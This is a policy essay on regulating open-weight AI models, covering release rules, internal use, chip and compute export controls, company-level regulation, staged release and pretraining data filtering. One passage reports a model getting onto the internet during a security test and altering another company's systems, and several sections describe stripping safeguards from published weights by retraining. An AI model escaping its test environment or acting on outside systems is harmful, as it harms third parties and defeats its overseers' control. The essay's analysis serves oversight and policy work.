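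One reply is that the answer may itself contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a missile part. That would justify controlling particular answers more easily than barring all foreigners from asking anything. The other reply is that the 2018 law also lets the department restrict activities that could help weapons programmes, so officials may not need to show that an item left the country. But Anthropic understood the government's concern to be about finding software flaws, and it isn't obvious that a power over weapons of mass destruction covers this. The department ended the controls after 18 days without explaining its theory, so the question remains open.

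Neither the 2025 rule nor the 2026 directive gave officials control over weights that a developer had decided to publish. The rule exempted published weights, and the directive worked only because Anthropic could turn off its servers.

### Proposals for approval before release, as with drugs

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal that draws on the history of the FDA, uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that show it is safe. The proposal covers only the largest AI projects and would require approval twice, before large-scale training and again before deployment. It lists unsanctioned deployment, in which a developer releases a model without approval, among the main difficulties.

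The training gate makes this proposal more than a release rule. If the regulator refuses permission to train, there are no weights to publish, leak or steal. With only the deployment gate, the regulator would have to rely on the developer to keep the finished model secure while awaiting a decision. Both gates work only if the developer is somewhere the regulator has power.

The closest bill in Congress to this is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not deploy a system without complying. Kwon and Casper quote the bill's definition of deployment as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Publishing weights meets that definition,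 so the bill has no gap like the one reported in the voluntary review. It is still weaker than drug approval, because developers would not have to pass the evaluation, only take part in it.

MacCarthy wants Congress to go further and ban from the American market any model that has not passed its safety assessment, whether open or closed, American or foreign.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for open-weight models. A drug company cooperates because it needs approval to start selling, but a developer that plans to give its weights away may have no sales that depend on approval. It may want customers for a related hosted service, attention from investors or influence abroad, and it can get some of these without American approval. A sales ban pressures such a developer only to the extent that it wants something else from the United States.

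Proposals that copy only the last step of drug regulation also leave out much of what the FDA does. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies submit trial plans and results before and during testing, so the regulator learns about a product long before it goes on sale. Under most of the AI rules, officials get little detailed information until a developer is ready to release a model.

### Internal use

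A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Kwon and Casper distinguish this internal use from development because the model is already doing useful work. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read the company's code, run programs on its servers or start training runs for the model's successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code. If such a model has a fault, no customer or outside researcher will discover it.

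A model can harm people outside the company that developed it without any customer using it. During a security test, a configuration error by the testing firm let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy uses the case to argue that open and closed models need the same testing.

The EU Act covers some internal use, because putting a system into service includes a company's own use of it in the Union. Its coverage of models is less clear, because the Act's scope mentions only placing them on the market. Under a recital, however, a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models that do real work inside a company, because staff need to connect them to tools and data. The Commission's guidelines also count a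 model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Two of the Act's exceptions are open to interpretation. One covers systems made solely for scientific research, and the other covers research, testing and development before release. Kwon and Casper argue that a company can't use the scientific exception for AI that speeds up its commercial development. In practice, where a model is used may matter more than either exception. If a company in San Francisco uses a model only to write code for its American staff, it doesn't seem to have put anything into service in the Union.

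Even where the EU rules apply, regulators receive less information about an internal model than about a released one. A developer must submit a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it places the model on the market. If the model stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a general description of the developer's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

California's and New York's laws address internal use explicitly, but only in part. Large developers must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. If forty engineers use a new model to write code, and the company comes to need it to meet deadlines, the company must decide for itself whether this use is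 extensive and on what day it became extensive.

The timing of reports is also a problem, because a company can keep changing a model it uses internally. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company sets its own criteria for when a change requires disclosure and could treat each small step as immaterial. The company must eventually file its quarterly summary, but the summary does not have to include the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check it.

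The federal bill has a more basic flaw, which is that officials could demand a developer's weights only if they knew that the developer had a system worth asking about. The bill's ban on deployment would not help, because a company that uses its system only internally has not deployed it. Kwon and Casper conclude that such a company could break the duty to participate for years without anyone outside noticing, unless an employee spoke up. Officials could at least use New York's register to find out which companies to ask, although it does not list their internal models.

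Kwon and Casper read legal texts as they stood in January 2026 and did not investigate what companies do, so their study shows where a company could avoid oversight but gives no evidence that any company has. A broad rule on internal use, meant to close these gaps, could require a report every time a team tries something new, because the same experiment can be both research and useful work. Illinois's audits may partly close the gaps in 2028 if auditors are allowed to examine internal models as well as published policies.

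### The case for keeping release rules

Some people defend release rules while accepting that files can be copied. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that an American ban on an open-weight model would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that governments still ban guns, pirated films and child sexual abuse material, although some people get them anyway. Most people find a model on a well-known site such as Hugging Face or run it on a large company's cloud servers, and both are subject to American law. A ban would leave the model on the dark web, where it would have little appeal to ordinary businesses.

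The comparison with guns is the weakest of these, because most people cannot copy a gun. Illegal images are a closer comparison, since they are also files. The law has made them much harder to find but has not eliminated them. MacCarthy gives no figures on how many people would stop using a banned model, but most Tornado Cash customers left after the sanctions, which suggests that legal risk can drive away a large share of lawful users.

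Whether that is enough depends on who causes the harm. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans, or a hospital that uses it to read scans, will buy from a supplier that gives it a contract and takes responsibility for faults, rather than download a forbidden model from an anonymous site to avoid a safety check. Release rules are suited to preventing harms from such uses because the organisations that could cause them on a large scale are also the most likely to obey. The rules are much less suited to preventing attacks on computer networks, because one capable group with a copy of a model can do serious damage.

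A check before publication also still binds developers that governments have jurisdiction over. Amazon and Meta both publish weights or plan to, and they have staff, property and customers in the United States and Europe. American or European authorities could require them to test a model and wait for the results before publishing it. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer can tolerate a pause of that length. The check would achieve most when the American model was ahead of every other open-weight model, because users could not download an equally good substitute.

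Regulators would also need to be able to test models. CEPS argues that the EU's legal text already covers most of the problem, and that the Commission's AI Office should be able to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. A regulator that has to wait weeks for access could hardly decide within a fortnight whether a model was safe to publish.

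Peng's objection remains strongest for a model that has already been released. If the United States banned GLM-5.3, a hospital's security team would stop using it to look for flaws in the hospital's network, but a criminal group abroad could keep using its copy to look for the same flaws.

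## Control through chips and computing power

A criminal group with a copy of a banned model still needs a computer to run it, and a developer needs thousands of specialised chips to train the next one. This is why there is interest in controlling hardware instead of files. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

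AI chips are physical objects, so customs officers can stop them, inspectors can count them, and nobody can copy them at home. They are expensive and go out of date quickly, so developers have to keep buying them. Their ownership is also unusually concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that since 2022 about 72 percent of new capacity has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) called computing power the only major ingredient of powerful AI that the United States can stop from spreading.

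### From the chip factory to the rented server

Several kinds of firm handle a chip before anyone runs a model on it, and American rules now apply to most of them. Equipment makers come first, because a factory cannot produce advanced chips without their machines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for chipmaking equipment, which already covered exports to China and Macau, to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

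Nvidia designs its chips but pays factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan to make them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, could once get controlled chips by having another company buy them. Factories must now presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have good evidence that it isn't. This also restricts some weaker chips, because an exporter who can't get reliable proof of their performance may not get a licence for them.

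The chips also need very fast memory, which other companies make and Huawei struggles to get. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory.

After that, server makers assemble the machines, distributors sell them, and data centres run them or rent them out. Control gets harder at the later stages because more firms are involved. One company makes the best chip-printing machines, but in 2024 reporters found nearly 100 shops in China that claimed to sell banned chips.

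### The instruments and their legal status

| Instrument | Who has to act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled chips | US law |
| Remote-access rule | Suppliers and data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | US law since 19 November, open to comment until 19 January 2027 |
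| Customer checks | Cloud firms and data centres | A condition of some chip licences. A duty covering all customers is a proposal. |
| Training-compute thresholds | Model developers | Law in the EU and some American states |
| Verification built into chips | Chip makers and owners | Proposal |

American export licences for chips depend largely on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Until January 2026, officials refused licences to send such chips to China by default. They now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory speed, according to Compute Law Blog. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing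 Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, customer checks and safeguards against remote use.

US export controls on advanced chips used to depend more on the destination than on the buyer. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have bought such chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia after the government stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, though nobody has established how many. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that the licence requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, wherever the subsidiary is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

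Chinese companies could still rent the chips from somebody else. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around shipment limits by renting computers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to provide controlled chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to give companies with Chinese parents more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre changes its use of the chips later. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

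Twelve million TPP is the combined performance of about 758 H200s, or of fewer newer chips. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, these H200s would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power to run a large model for many customers, but not enough at one site to train a leading model quickly.

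It could try renting from several sites. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, but counts separate ones individually. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing apart. Splitting the work seriously hampers training, because the chips constantly exchange results, but it hardly affects answering users' questions.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file reports. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports a further exemption for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. The same chips can train a language model, so officials will have to find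 out what customers who claim this exemption are computing.

To comply, data centres must find out who owns their customers, which is difficult if the customer is a shell company. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for customer checks even if officials don't intend to block anybody, because without them the American government cannot know how China uses computing power. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring cloud access under export law, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, but did not become law before the department acted.

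Training-compute thresholds apply to developers rather than chip suppliers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 33 trillion tokens. Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real model because developers don't disclose how much text they used. A regulator could check the developer's figure against its chips and electricity bills.

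The proposals for verification would build the check into the chip. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, discusses several:

- With attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the work it is doing, which an inspector can check without trusting the owner.
- A compute cap would limit how much work a chip does without such a statement.
- Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would add a secure component that enforces agreed rules on the chip.
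- Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside permitted places. One way to check its location is to time its reply to a trusted server. A signal can't outrun light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

Older chips lack these features, but this matters less for training as their share of computing power shrinks. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, if every new chip carried a verification feature, about half of all the computing power ever sold would have it after nine months and three-quarters after eighteen. The older chips would still run today's open-weight models.

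### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers usually store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes, but users can round them to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of quality. The table compares the memory Kimi K3 needs with the memory needed by a small model of 8 billion parameters.

| | Kimi K3 | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 8 billion |
| Memory at 16 bits each | 5,600 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
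| Memory at 8 bits each | 2,800 gigabytes | 8 gigabytes |
| Memory at 4 bits each | 1,400 gigabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Hardware for the 4-bit version | Ten H200s, or five of Nvidia's newer B300s | A laptop with 16 gigabytes |

These figures cover only the weights, and the computer needs some extra memory for the conversation. K3 reduces the computation for each token by using only 16 of its 896 "experts", or blocks of weights. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, estimates that this amounts to about 50 billion parameters per token. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory.

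K3 is too large for any laptop, but its 4-bit version fits on one rented server with eight B300s, which has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so the whole server would cost about $58 an hour. A hobbyist couldn't afford to leave it running, but a criminal gang that expects a large ransom could.

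A user who accepts slower output may not need an AI chip. At 4 bits each, 50 billion parameters take up 25 gigabytes, so an ordinary server with enough memory, reading 500 gigabytes a second, could produce at most 20 tokens a second, compared with about 62 from Moonshot's own service.

### Which users a compute rule covers after publication

After Moonshot published K3's weights, a rule on computing power could still cover a company that wanted to serve the model to millions of people or train a successor, because both take many chips. The November rule covers such companies if they are Chinese and rent chips abroad. It does not cover someone who rents a single server, which is far below the threshold, or a company from outside the embargoed countries and Macau. A cloud firm that checked every customer might notice a suspicious one, but only if it looked at what customers were doing as well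 as who they were.

People who already own the hardware are even harder to cover, because once they have a small model they need nothing more from a supplier. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let anyone run compressed models on a home computer, where no cloud firm can monitor them.

### Evidence that the limits bind

Leaders at the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that they are short of computing power, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Unnamed people told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of its overseas computing power, which has not happened. The newspaper also reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. Better safeguards against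 distillation caused part of that delay, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

The November rule has also affected the market for rented chips. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since then, by the research firm SemiAnalysis's count, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of a B300 chip fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November. Lower prices make it cheaper for everybody the rule does not cover to run a downloaded model.

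The effect of export limits depends on whether governments keep them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. With unrestricted sales of H200 chips, it would have 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

### How much leaks

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

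The researchers combined two methods to make the estimate. First, they added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false claims and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seller probably handled, which gave a median of about 700,000.

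The estimate is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips is detected. If the share is 10 percent, each detected chip represents ten smuggled ones, but if it is 80 percent, each represents only 1.25. Two cases also dominate the list of allegations. American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations on the list in court.

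Customs records provide a way to check for chip smuggling without relying on smugglers or investigators, much as air samples did for CFCs. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Other records show smaller leaks. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips within larger contracts over about six months. It also found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

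None of these figures include rented chips, and renting was generally legal for most of this period. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described cloud access as an easy way around the chip controls. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot made Kimi K3, the best open-weight model of the summer, partly with chips that the controls should have kept from it.

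Better training methods let developers do more with the computing power they still have. Moonshot says it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous model. At that rate, a developer could lose 60 percent of its computing power and still train as good a model as before. Moonshot's rivals could gain too, because it had published two of its methods for anyone to use.

### Weights as encryption, chips as centrifuges

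The case for moving control to hardware rests on a comparison with two older technologies. Published weights resemble the encryption software PGP, which nobody could recall once people had copied it. Chips look more like uranium-enrichment centrifuges, which are hard to make and which international inspectors can count. If the comparison is right, governments are wasting effort on controlling weights and should control chips instead. Gomes argues that limits on open weights push users towards unmonitored services and smuggled hardware, and wants an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

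Gomes also makes a fairness argument. Only 39 countries host large public cloud sites, so for many others a downloaded model is the most practical way to have their own AI. Controlling hardware does not solve this problem. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, and Brazil is one of the five countries whose buyers now face the licence requirement.

Centrifuges have few uses, but the same AI chip can be used to read hospital scans, recommend shoes or help someone break into a bank. An inspector can't tell how chips are being used by counting them.

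The need for large numbers of chips may not last either. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Its weights take up 375 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so they fit on two B300s, while K3's need five. As models need less hardware to reach a given level of ability, more of the dangerous uses will be possible on machines too common to control. Chip controls can delay this by slowing the developers who train the models, but they cannot stop someone with a large enough machine from running a published model.

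Verification would also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Anyone with access to a log of the work on every chip could see what a hospital, a newspaper or an opposition party was computing, and a government able to switch off chips abroad could use that power in a trade dispute. Foreign buyers could be as wary of such chips as customers were of the Clipper chip, which had government access built in. Checking only very large clusters would spare most users, but it would also exempt a gang with one server.

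Critics also say the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, another Washington think tank, thinks they will delay China by a few years at most. But the Institute for Security and Technology found that permitting some chip sales did not appear to change China's push to make its own. This suggests that China would pursue its own chips under either policy, although tighter controls could still affect the pace. For now, Huawei's output is too small to replace what Nvidia could sell. A delay of a few years may also be useful if defenders use the time.

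### Scoring the controls and spotting failure

| Question | Chinese companies training or serving large models | People running published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What event triggers the duty, and who answers for it? | Holds. Suppliers answer for exports and transfers, and data centres need a licence for large Chinese customers. | Fails. Running a model on one machine triggers no duty. |
| 2. Can people get the technology without that event? | Partly. Nobody can copy a chip, but smugglers may have supplied a third of China's computing power. | Fails. A laptop runs a small model, and one rented server runs K3. |
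| 3. Can an authority see the event and act in time? | Partly. Trade records and inspections give independent evidence, but often months or years later. | Fails on private machines. Cloud firms could see some rented use. |
| 4. Can anyone undo the release? | Partly. Officials can seize chips or end a rental, but not recall a model already trained on them. | Fails. Both the weights and the machines are already out. |
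| 5. Who is still covered if determined users go round, and do they cause the harm? | Partly. The controls still slow the developers whose models other people download. | Fails for hacking, where one group with one server can do serious damage. |

Several measurements would show that the controls on large users are failing:

- Importing countries record far more servers than the exporting countries say they sent.
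- Inspectors find fewer chips at a data centre than its owner bought.
- The black-market price of a banned server, which Downing puts at $2.8 million for a rack of B300s, falls towards the legal price while Chinese demand stays high.
- Chinese companies rent from many separate data centres, each just under 12 million TPP, or a surprising number of them claim to run recommendation systems.
- Moonshot and Z.ai keep to their usual release schedules well after February 2027, and efficiency gains do not explain it.
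- Huawei secures enough fast memory to raise its output well above 4 percent of Nvidia's.
- A model that fits on a laptop passes a hacking test that previously took one the size of K3. In that case, the chip controls could be working exactly as intended and still not prevent the harm.

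## Duties on developers before weights are published

Chip controls do little to restrict a published model that runs on one rented server. Before publication, the developer can keep every copy from circulating by withholding the weights. A legal duty on the developer can therefore limit the model's spread, provided that the duty applies before the weights are published and the developer is within the law's jurisdiction.

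### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large AI developers as companies. Most other proposals cover either particular uses of AI, such as hiring, or models defined by some property, usually the amount of computation used to train them.

Some researchers think training computation is becoming a worse guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Training computation is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training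 text. Lawmakers could instead base these duties on a model's dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

Rules on use burden many more people than rules on developers do. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read a 2025 Texas bill, it might have required a small business that advertised a job on social media to write a risk management plan, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Users also can't do much about faults that arise in training.

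Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. A law could instead count only spending on computing power, or it could combine a financial test with a training threshold, as California, New York and Illinois do.

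They take no position on how strict the duties should be. The lightest law would require a company to report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and on how it had tested for them. The company would also report major decisions between those reports. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or independent auditors. The strictest would resemble the regulation of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

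Requiring companies to report on fixed dates closes much of the internal-use gap because the duty applies whether or not they release a model. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, uses it to trade on the financial markets and never offers it to anyone. A release rule would never apply, but the company would have to include the model in its June report. Nobody would have to decide whether daily retraining had produced a "new" model, either. The regulator would still depend on the company to report honestly, so the company could leave the trading model out unless inspectors or auditors could look for it.

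Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. What a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. The bank comparison fits hosted models, because their developers keep changing and monitoring them. Published weights are more like the drug, since nothing the company does later alters the copies. The most important duties on developers of open-weight models are therefore those that apply before publication.

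### Developers that a spending threshold misses

A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice.

Small developers are harder to cover because spending thresholds become outdated as training gets cheaper. At the rate researchers estimated for text prediction, a model that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost about $125 million in two years, and the threshold would miss its developer. Rising spending across the industry causes the opposite error, since the threshold then covers companies whose models are unremarkable.

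Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a threshold based on companies to need fewer updates than one based on models, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is plausible if the aim is to monitor those companies, but it is less reassuring for open weights, because a developer some months behind can still publish a dangerous model. They admit they have no very good answer to risks from models behind the frontier. They doubt that limits on possessing such models would work without close international cooperation, and worry about how such limits would affect personal liberty.

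Foreign developers can fall outside the law no matter how much they spend. Congress could write a definition that covers Moonshot or Z.ai, but inspectors would need China's permission to visit either company.

### Testing the model that other people will make

The most useful thing to require of a covered developer is a realistic test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 explains what that involves. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai, which publishes its own weights and so has an interest in rules it can accept.

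Under the framework, developers should measure what a well-resourced outsider could get out of a model without its safeguards, which ordinary tests leave in place. Before the weights are published, the developer's staff remove the safeguards, train the model for a dangerous task and measure the result. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025 for biological and hacking misuse, then compared the modified models with existing open and closed ones to estimate how much risk publication would add. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for testing open-weight models under malicious retraining.

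Comparing a new model with those people can already download matters because publishing an equally capable one adds little risk. But small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the best freely available score on a hacking test by 5 percent, together they raise it by 63 percent, even though each increase looked minor when the developer approved the release.

The framework also sets a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a hosted model, because open weights have no host to reduce some of the risk. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the model, and people without that skill can then run it.

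Developers then sort each model into one of three zones. They can publish a green model in full, because the risk remains broadly acceptable even if someone modifies it maliciously. They should release a yellow model in stages or with restrictions. If a model is red, they suspend publication and evaluate the model again.

Z.ai delayed publishing the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks as part of a staged release. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and Z.ai then widened hosted access before publishing the weights. The staged release gave defenders some notice, but anyone willing to wait could still get the model's hacking ability.

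The framework is voluntary, and the developer chooses the zone. A law could require an outside tester with full access to the weights to confirm the choice. In the United States, a law that let officials forbid publication outright might face the same free-speech challenge that the licensing of encryption code did.

### Restricted access and theft

Developers can also offer something between full publication and none. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers, which an independent body would assign:

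- Tier 1 is for learning. Anyone could download these models, whose abilities are deliberately limited.
- Tier 2 is for research and development. Users would register and accept conditions that tighten as models become more capable.
- Tier 3 is for the most capable models. Vetted organisations could use them, but the public could not download the weights.

The body would rate each model on its ability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would decide its tier. A tutoring program of modest ability could be placed in tier 3 if it acted for long periods without supervision. A model whose safeguards people can remove would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until the developer had better evidence. Because most current safeguards are easy to remove, that provision alone could affect a large share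 of open-weight models.

The proposal would concentrate the most capable AI in fewer hands. Because weights leak and some developers abroad will publish anyway, it is meant only to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

Letting approved users download the weights is much riskier than letting them use a hosted model. Suppose a developer sends the weights to 200 approved researchers, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Meta's LLaMA leaked under this kind of arrangement.

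A developer that withholds a model also has to protect it from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a rule about models can miss part of this duty. A company may guard its weights well but be careless with its unpublished training methods, which a foreign government could steal and use to train powerful models. It may also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A rule that applies to the company can cover both failures.

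Companies that sell access to a hosted model already have a strong commercial reason to protect its weights. A developer that plans to give its weights away next month loses much less if someone steals them today, though the theft would defeat the purpose of a staged release. Regulators may need to press such a developer harder to secure its weights before release.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

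Most safeguards train a finished model to refuse requests or to suppress harmful information it has learned. Filtering keeps text containing such information out of the training data, so a person who removes the refusals can get less of it from the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the training text. They chose a body of biological knowledge related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so that they could publish their results.

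The filter first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. It removed those containing at least two, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. For the last phase of training, one version added a second stage, in which a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

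The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed biology, scoring no better than chance in some formats, but they did about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps. The one the researchers tested for comparison failed even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

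EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the study, distinguishes resistance from robustness in *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter article on the work. It does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hopes that resistance will be enough against people who have little data.

Filtering has other limits. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one. No defence they tried withstood further training combined with a relevant passage in the prompt. The models were also small by current standards, and the test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon maker would need.

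O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard costs under $100 in computing if suitable data is at hand. However, the biology questions and documents used in the study had cost more than $200,000 to create. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard the missing text is to find or write, and nobody has measured that for truly dangerous material.

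Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering by removing viral proteins from the training data of protein sequence models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly changed on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Retraining on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance and cost about $80 at most. Filtering gives little protection against a determined person when the missing data is easy to get, as these sequences were.

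The original result has also become less certain. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the advantage of filtering could vanish or reverse.

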